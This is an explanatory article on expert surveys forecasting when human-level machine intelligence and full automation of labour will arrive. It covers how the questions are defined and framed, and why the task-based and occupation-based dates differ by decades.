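# Expert Surveys on When Advanced AI Will Arrive, and What Its "Full Potential" Would Mean

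## What surveys ask when they date advanced AI

Since 1972, researchers have surveyed people who work in artificial intelligence (AI) or forecast for a living about when machines will be able to do what humans do. The results usually reach the public as a single year, and these years differ by decades, sometimes even within one survey.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time surveying authors from leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), used the 2023 answers to compute a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less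 a bundle of tasks. Grace and her co-authors write that they do not know the reason for the gap. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the 2024 wave moved the dates earlier, to 2042 and 2098, which still left a gap of 56 years.

### One point on a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts draw a curve through them. This curve, called a cumulative distribution function, starts near zero and rises over time. Its height at any year is the probability that the event has happened by then. The "date" in a headline is usually the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

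A hypothetical respondent in 2023 gives the event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. Her headline date is 2063. But she also sees a 10% chance that it happens by 2033, which might matter much more to a government, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2123 or never. The 80% in between covers ninety years, with 40 points of probability in the thirty years before 2063 and 40 in the sixty years after, so 2063 is not her most likely year. A colleague who felt sure that the event would happen between 2058 and 2068 could have the same headline date but disagree with her about almost everything that matters for planning.

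Some respondents' forecasts never reach 100% probability. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences in which any answer of more than 5,000 years counted as "never". Of the 164 people who finished the questionnaire, 15 gave at least one such answer.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) lists their median answers for human-level machines: 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, and 90% by 2075. In the 2023 ESPAI, the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations depends heavily on the probability chosen. At 10%, the forecasts are only a decade apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. At 80%, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts them at 2110 and 2843. The 2843 figure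 reflects a minority of respondents whose curves rise extremely slowly, and it shouldn't be taken seriously as a date. Adamczewski urges anyone who reports such a survey to give two points on the curve and never the 50% year alone, which seems right.

### The events behind the names

*Human-level AI* is the loosest term in use. It means a machine about as able as a person, but doesn't specify which person or which abilities. Matching a typical adult is a much lower bar than matching the best specialist in every field.

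The meaning of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) has changed between surveys. Müller and Bostrom meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The ESPAI definition is stricter: HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs a human partner. "Every" means that a single task machines can't yet do can delay the date by decades. "More cheaply" excludes a robot surgeon that operates superbly but costs ten times as much as a human one. The only exception is that respondents should ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

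*Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is the ESPAI's version for occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The survey leads up to this question differently. AI Impacts first asks respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asks them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and finally asks about all occupations.

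The difference between automating tasks and automating jobs matters even when AI can do well under 100% of tasks. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues give the example of an AI system that might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with broad human-level ability, and every survey or forecaster using the term has to supply a test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, collects several. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, while other definitions require the versatility of a well-educated adult or the ability to pursue complex goals without human direction. Whether AGI has already arrived can depend on the definition. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, describing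 AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that AGI, so described, already exists. A poll this small is weak evidence of the field's opinion, but it shows how much a milder definition can change the answer.

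A survey can instead ask about something measurable. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. Anyone will be able to check that forecast, but it covers a much narrower event. Success at a day's programming doesn't show when a machine could do other work, such as rewiring a house.

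The term *transformative AI* differs in that it defines AI by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues trace it to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a change is hard to ask about in a questionnaire, so later writers have substituted something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues defined it as AI that replaces humans in 50% or more of economically useful work, and noted that specialists had no agreed threshold. They left the term out of their questionnaire and asked when AI systems could do given percentages of the tasks people are paid to do.

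### Able to do the work, or doing it

That substitution blurs feasibility and adoption, a distinction that matters throughout the subject. *Feasibility* means that a machine could do the work. *Adoption* means that machines are doing it, in hospitals and on building sites, with someone paying for them. Karnofsky's definition requires adoption, since an invention that stays in the laboratory causes no revolution, but the 2018 questionnaire covered only feasibility.

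The ESPAI also asks about feasibility. For its list of individual tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...", even if no lab chooses to. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". So 2116 is the year by which there is an even chance that machines *could* take over every occupation. They might actually replace workers much later or never.

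Readers, including experts, often miss this distinction. Sarma and colleagues write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the question excludes deployment. (Language models drafted most of that report, though its human authors checked it.) Some respondents may have made the same mistake. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention that people might take FAOL to mean adoption, based on their experience of testing the questions. They also suspect that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but forget it when they think about tasks. If either is true, part of the 69-year gap comes from respondents answering a different question from the one they were asked.

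When AI will be able to do a job and how long adoption will then take are separate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is a rare case of one commentator giving both. The blogger defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. An economist who expects little effect on employment before 2045 could consistently accept his AGI dates.

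### Two ways to ask, and what to assume

Surveys use two types of question to plot how likely a respondent thinks HLMI is to arrive by a given time. A *fixed-probabilities question* asks in how many years there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. A *fixed-years question* asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both give points on the same curve, so in principle it shouldn't matter which one a person gets.

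Survey answers depend heavily on whether the question asks for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts gives each format to a random half of the respondents, and Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers from 2023. When the question was how many years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When the question was how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when different wordings of the same question get different answers. Grace and colleagues cannot tell which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

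A survey date can also depend on an assumption. Respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before the HLMI question, but not before the FAOL question. Their HLMI answers are therefore *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if the assumption is true. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that condition, but also sees a 20% chance that a war or other catastrophe would halt research first. Her unconditional probability of HLMI by 2047 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so her unconditional 50% date is later than 2047.

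The missing condition probably doesn't explain by itself why the FAOL dates are so late. Adamczewski reads the occupations curve as reaching only 20% in 2051, when the tasks curve is slightly above 50%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would need to see roughly a 60% chance that something stops the research before mid-century, and perhaps a few do.

Other conditional questions have no calendar date. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists at some point and estimate how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. The median answers were 20% and 80%. Respondents could give the same answers whether they expected HLMI in 2035 or 2150.

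### What "full potential" could mean

AI's "full potential" has no agreed definition, but it refers to something later, or at least larger, than most of these events. It can mean the point beyond which no machine could become more capable. It can mean machines actually doing every job instead of people. Or it can mean the complete economic effect of AI, once firms and institutions have reorganised around it and the gains have stopped growing.

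The surveys ask about milestones close to each reading, but none matches exactly. HLMI compares machines with human workers, so a machine could qualify and still have enormous room for improvement. Respondents in 2023 also saw this room. Assuming HLMI exists, they gave a median probability of 10% that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and 60% within thirty. FAOL resembles the replacement of all labour but doesn't require adoption. Transformative AI concerns economic effect, but it marks the arrival of a very large change rather than its completion.

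### What stands behind the year 2047

Any survey date depends on the event, the question format, the assumptions, the respondents and the calculation. The 2047 date refers to HLMI in its strict sense, assumes that science continues undisturbed, and is based on an even mixture of fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. The respondents had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%; 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, and 774 others answered the one on FAOL. Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents' knowledge of AI research does not make them skilled forecasters.

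The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same replies. He pooled the task and occupation answers with equal weight, used a more flexible curve and took the median instead of the average, which gave a 50% date of 2073 for full automation.

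## The first estimates, 1950 to 2013

Forecasts that put machine intelligence about fifty years away predate the surveys. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion digits could play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

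Turing's forecast was modest. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, and a machine could meet Turing's condition even if seven in ten interrogators identified it correctly. The questioning would last only five minutes, and the machine wouldn't need to be able to do anyone's job. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He offered both forecasts as conjectures, which he thought harmless as long as nobody confused them with proven facts.

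Some of the researchers who followed him expected faster progress. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), concludes from histories of the field that some, though not all, of the earliest AI researchers thought a couple of decades might be enough. One of its examples comes second-hand from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Chess may have encouraged this optimism, since some researchers believed that a program that mastered it would have captured the core of human thought.

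### Two polls with an open end

The earliest known poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, of the University of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, published the results in *Nature* in 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", who estimated how many years it would be before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" would exist. The article gives almost no other details of the method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

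The respondents seem to have had five options: 5 years, 10, 20, 50, or more than 50. Michie printed the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give its values as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. They label these as percentages, but the values add up to 62, close to the number of people polled, so they are probably head counts. If so, 44 of the 62 respondents, or 71%, chose 50 years or more. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 answers and puts the median at 50 years, or 2022.

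The 2022 figure is much less precise than it looks. Someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and AI Impacts suggests that some people may have rounded up. Another 25 people chose "more than 50", which could mean 60 years, 600 years or perhaps never. Nobody can calculate an average from these answers. The respondents also gave no probabilities, so "50 years" might mean an even chance by 2022 or near certainty, depending on the person.

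Michie wrote that forecasts like those in his poll lacked an objective basis and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion. He thought complete "working models" of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, were not very far off, but he put off discussing how much longer near-human performance would take. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked about more concrete things in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between, to estimate dates for prototypes and commercial versions of particular AI products. They considered machines "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought.

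The open-ended category was an even bigger problem in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which many people consider the founding of the field. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless devices over three days. The organisers didn't publish the results, but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published a selection. One question was about the earliest date when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 6 were for within 10 years, 3 for 11 to 25 years, 14 for 26 to 50 years, 50 (41%) for more than 50 years and 50 (41%) for never.

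Many of the voters may not have been experts, so the result doesn't show that 82% of AI experts expected to wait more than half a century. Müller and Bostrom describe an audience that included all the living participants of the 1956 conference, a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a few theoreticians. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a warning by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many respondents were probably college students. The median vote falls in the "more than 50 years" category, which puts the median date after 2056, but the votes can't show how long after.

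Muehlhauser also worried that some voters took the question to be partly about consciousness. Another vote on the same day gives this some support. Asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) chose "never". The two answers don't strictly conflict, because understanding how to do something isn't the same as doing it, but the gap between 41% and 14% probably means that many of the "never" votes were a reaction to the words "every other aspect". On a third question about the brain, 26 of 89 voters chose "within the next 100 years or more", an option that rules out almost nothing.

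### Asking for a probability

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, let respondents name any year and attach a probability to it, which made an open-ended category unnecessary. They surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for artificial general intelligence researchers. Respondents filled in the questionnaire on paper and not anonymously, and Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown.

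Baum and his co-authors asked about four milestones: passing a Turing test, passing a third-grade school exam (for children of about nine), doing research worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human ability altogether. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of the school exam by 2030, the Turing test by 2040 and Nobel-level research by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of passing the Turing test were 2020 and 2075. This 55-year range shows how little confidence respondents had in the 2040 date, which a tick next to "50 years" would not show.

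The respondents agreed little on the order in which AI would reach the milestones, except that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the others. The medians run from schoolchild to conversationalist to scientist, but each was calculated separately, so few respondents may have expected that sequence.

When the survey's respondents imagined $100 billion in extra funding, their dates moved by only a few years. A typing error in the questionnaire gave some of them a figure of $1 billion instead. Perhaps they thought the field was short of ideas, not funds, or perhaps their dates were general impressions rather than calculations that funding could change.

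Baum and colleagues report that most experts expect human-level AI within the coming decades. This holds for the people they surveyed at an AGI conference, but people who attend such conferences have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on. The same applies to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which surveyed 35 people at another conference on machine intelligence. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150, assuming no global catastrophe. The announcement of the results calls it a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly judged that most surveys of this type suffered from strong sampling bias.

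### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom tried to improve on this by giving one questionnaire to four groups. They defined HLMI more loosely than the ESPAI does, as machine intelligence that could match a typical human in most professions. They coined the term to avoid phrases like "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with one camp. The definition caused problems. One expert wrote back that he or she couldn't say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations on a list or the ones most people work in.

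| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI: participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
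| TOP100: the 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians. Anyone who belonged to two groups is counted in both, so there may have been slightly fewer than 170 respondents. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never", and were asked to assume that science continued without major disruption. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most, hoping that people would think about what was involved before picking a year.

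The often-quoted date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. It is the median of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The authors partly acknowledge this by giving the 50% date as "2040-2050" in their summary. The AGI and PT-AI groups together provided 115 of the 170 replies, and both consisted of people who had attended conferences that the authors had organised or hosted. The group of most cited researchers, with 29 replies, is probably the survey's best sample of mainstream AI research.

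The PT-AI and AGI participants' 50% dates are only eight years apart, even though Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI group as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily and the AGI group as committed to building general intelligence. The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 60% for the median PT-AI participant and 50% for the median top-cited author.

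The strongest sceptics may have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To test for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's average, while the one from PT-AI gave dates later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. It also left out the 25 people who did not respond either time, who are presumably the ones most like Dreyfus.

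Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. Only 7 respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance, but 28, or one in six, did so for a 90% chance. If the medians also exclude these answers, then the median date for a 90% chance, 2075, is too early. The mean date for a 50% chance, 2081, could be too late, because a few people who name a year in the distant future can raise it by decades, and nobody can offset them by naming a year in the past.

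Some answers also suggest that people weren't reading carefully. In the question about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, so most of the thirty must have named a year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of existing. They may have misunderstood the "no method" option. Müller and Bostrom said that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

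### Old predictions and a misread spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala already had theoretical reasons to expect the dates to be poor. Specialists make good judgements when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, but someone who forecasts the first human-level AI normally gets none. Estimating when somebody will have a new idea is also much harder than estimating how long a known job will take. They complain that many forecasters predict AI from faster computers without arguing that no new ideas are needed.

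To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave one, and the median expert's date for a collection of expert opinions. He left dates for partial or superhuman AI unchanged. The conversion required some guesswork, since "within thirty years" might be a range or a deadline. AI Impacts later pointed out that under these rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart. Armstrong also included his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, though he says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

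Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common. They tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and it failed. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

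That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column dividing experts from non-experts. Its "expert authority" column, with 62 entries, recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. The label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, but not experts who used a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post under the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

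The groups do differ when the forecasters are sorted properly. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the database with 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions. It also sorted the forecasters by field and recorded the date from which each thought AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2030 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The groups are very small, with only six futurists and six "others", but the 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher is similar to what one would expect from the conference surveys.

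The finding that predictions cluster at a fixed distance partly held up. For Grace's post, Armstrong re-sorted the original predictions into the same four groups, this time counting those between 10 and 25 years ahead. They made up 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers and 47% of those by futurists, but 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. He still saw a clear tendency to cluster in every group except the last. That seems generous for the other AI researchers, since almost as many of their predictions (23%) were more than 75 years ahead.

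AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 implied similar waits for AI, with a correlation of only 0.13 between a prediction's date and the wait. This fits the joke, but most predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the wait had little time to change. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law held up better. In the edited data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

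AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. For example, the median date was 2040 among AGI-09 respondents and 2033 among AGI researchers who had volunteered a date in public. This is likely because people are more eager to publish an exciting forecast than a dull one, while a questionnaire also reaches those who would otherwise have kept quiet.

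This may explain part of the early researchers' reputation for wild optimism. All six of the pre-1980 predictions in the edited dataset gave AI less than thirty years, the median wait across the whole dataset. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. But in Michie's poll, which had about ten times as many people, most chose fifty years or more. The optimism may also have been real but faded by 1972, when Dreyfus published a book-length attack on the field and a critical British government review was forthcoming. There is only one poll from the period, so there is no good way to tell.

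## Tasks or occupations in the 2016 survey

For the first ESPAI in 2016, AI Impacts kept Müller and Bostrom's term HLMI but dropped the vague phrases "typical human" and "most professions" from its definition. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, explain that they made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding, which should lead to later dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives 2057 as the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI on the question most like Müller and Bostrom's, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey.

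The more precise wording still did not make the answers consistent. When the researchers asked a smaller group about occupations instead of tasks, that group's predicted date was 77 years later.

### One survey, two versions

The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 21% of them (352) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation offered payment for a 12-minute survey but didn't mention its subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would have no special reason to take part.

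Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though the gap in citations seems larger than that. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the differences probably had little effect on the HLMI forecasts.

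Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. There were 259 responses about HLMI and 97 about FAOL, before the analysts removed invalid ones. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have held similar opinions on average, and a large difference between their answers should come from the questions. The gap is also between groups, so perhaps no individual respondent would have given dates 77 years apart.

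### Every task, any occupation

HLMI requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL requires that, for every occupation, it be possible to build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. "The task" here refers to the occupation. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

The reverse doesn't hold, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. FAOL also asks only for machines that *could be built*, while HLMI asks for machines that *can* do the work. FAOL looks like the easier milestone on both counts, and AI Impacts notes that HLMI logically has to come after it. In terms of probability, for any year *t*:

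P(HLMI by *t*) ≤ P(FAOL by *t*)

The 50% date for HLMI therefore can't be earlier than the 50% date for FAOL. Yet the averaged curves gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, while FAOL reached 10% only after 20 years and 50% after 122. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 120.)

This reversal appears in the raw median answers, so the curves didn't create it. AI Impacts lists those answers for both the fixed-probabilities and the fixed-years questions.

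| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last to be automated | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% | 3% |
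| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

The last figure covers 40 years because of a typing error in the questionnaire.

The raw gap is 50 years, or 60 according to the 2017 paper, which gives the FAOL median as 100 years. Fitting curves to the answers widened the gap to 77 years. Respondents who were asked for probabilities were asked about no more than 50 years ahead, and the median respondent gave FAOL a 3% chance by then. For these respondents, everything beyond 50 years came from the fitted curve, so the figure of 122 years depends a good deal on the curve's shape.

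The gap also appears among researchers educated in different regions, so it isn't due to one unusual group. Among those who took their first degree in Asia, the aggregate 50% dates were 30 years away for HLMI and 104 for FAOL. Among those who took it in North America, they were 74 and 169 years away. Both groups put FAOL more than seventy years after HLMI, despite disagreeing widely about both dates.

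### The gap in four waves

| Wave | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap | Wait for FAOL ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Some published dates differ slightly from these. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves gives the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. The 2138 date matches the original 122 years. Portfolio, the source of the 2024 dates, gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. These differences change the gap by no more than two years.

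As the last column shows, the expected wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and about four times as long by 2024. The answers have therefore moved further apart in proportion. The gap in years has narrowed since 2022 because both events are now expected sooner, so the narrowing may not mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

The FAOL date is also much less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. This is probably partly because only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022. The date also lies so far out on the curve that a few very late answers can shift it by decades. But small samples can't explain the gap between the two dates, which was still 69 years in 2023, when the FAOL question got 774 answers.

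### What people had just been thinking about

Just before answering their question, the FAOL group gave dates for the automation of four particular jobs and of an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The HLMI group did not do this before answering theirs.

If the questions leading up to FAOL cause the gap, people's FAOL dates should be close to the date they have just given for a very hard job, and they are. The 2016 medians were 100 years for the late occupation and 90 for FAOL. The FAOL figure should be larger, but the difference is small and most people were obviously giving round numbers.

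The two answers also moved together between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people who gave years for fixed probabilities, using averages that leave out the most extreme replies. The wait for a 50% chance of FAOL shortened by about 38 years, and the wait for the late occupation by 32. The wait for HLMI shortened by only 12 years, and for truck drivers it hardly changed.

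If the run-up explanation is right, people would also give much earlier dates for FAOL if they were asked about it without the run-up. Nobody knows whether they would, because the question came after the run-up in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The run-up may have improved the FAOL answers rather than distorted them. All occupations are automatable only when the last one is, so a person who thinks of the hardest job and repeats its date has answered correctly. Perhaps the HLMI group made the mistake, by thinking of typical tasks when the word "every" meant that the question was about the hardest one.

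This mistake can be large. Suppose ten difficult tasks remain, and each has a 90% chance of being something machines can do by a certain year. Someone who thinks of one typical task will answer 90%. But if the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real tasks aren't independent, since one breakthrough might solve several, so the right answer would probably be between 35% and 90%.

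There is some evidence that HLMI respondents overlooked hard cases. Their median date in 2016 was 40 years away, while the other group put the automation of AI researchers 50 years away. Together, these answers imply that machines will be able to do every task ten years before they can do the job of an AI researcher. The 2023 results also put HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and before AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, though that last example is doubtful because human mathematicians haven't solved these problems either.

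The HLMI group in the 2016 survey is unlikely to have taken its idea of a "task" from easy examples such as folding laundry or playing Angry Birds. Those examples were in the list of 32 tasks, which came well after the HLMI questions near the beginning of the questionnaire.

### Catastrophe and slow adoption

Only the HLMI question carried the assumption that science continues undisturbed. If this causes the gap, the FAOL respondents of 2016 must have thought a catastrophe far likelier than the roughly 60% that the 2023 answers would require. At twenty years, the median probability was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. If the only difference was that FAOL respondents allowed for disruption, then:

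10% × P(no disruption within 20 years) = 0.01%

The typical respondent would then have been 99.9% sure that something would stop AI research before 2036. The figure of 0.01% probably just means "practically never", but even if it were 1%, the chance of a disruption would have to be 90%. The same group gave a 75% chance that truck drivers' work could be automated within those twenty years, also without any assumption about science continuing, so they don't seem to have expected research to collapse.

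The missing assumption could still account for a few years of the gap. A survey could easily measure this by stating the assumption to a random half of each group.

It is harder to rule out that respondents were thinking about adoption, as Sarma and colleagues were when they described the question. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy, so a hurried respondent could easily have estimated when adoption would happen instead.

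Respondents seem to have been judging how hard the work is, rather than when employers would adopt automation. The median 50% date was 30 years away for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. If respondents had been predicting adoption, they should have given surgeons the later date, because licences, legal liability and public trust protect surgeons' jobs, while employers of AI researchers are keen to automate. Respondents may also have had an unusually high opinion of their own profession.

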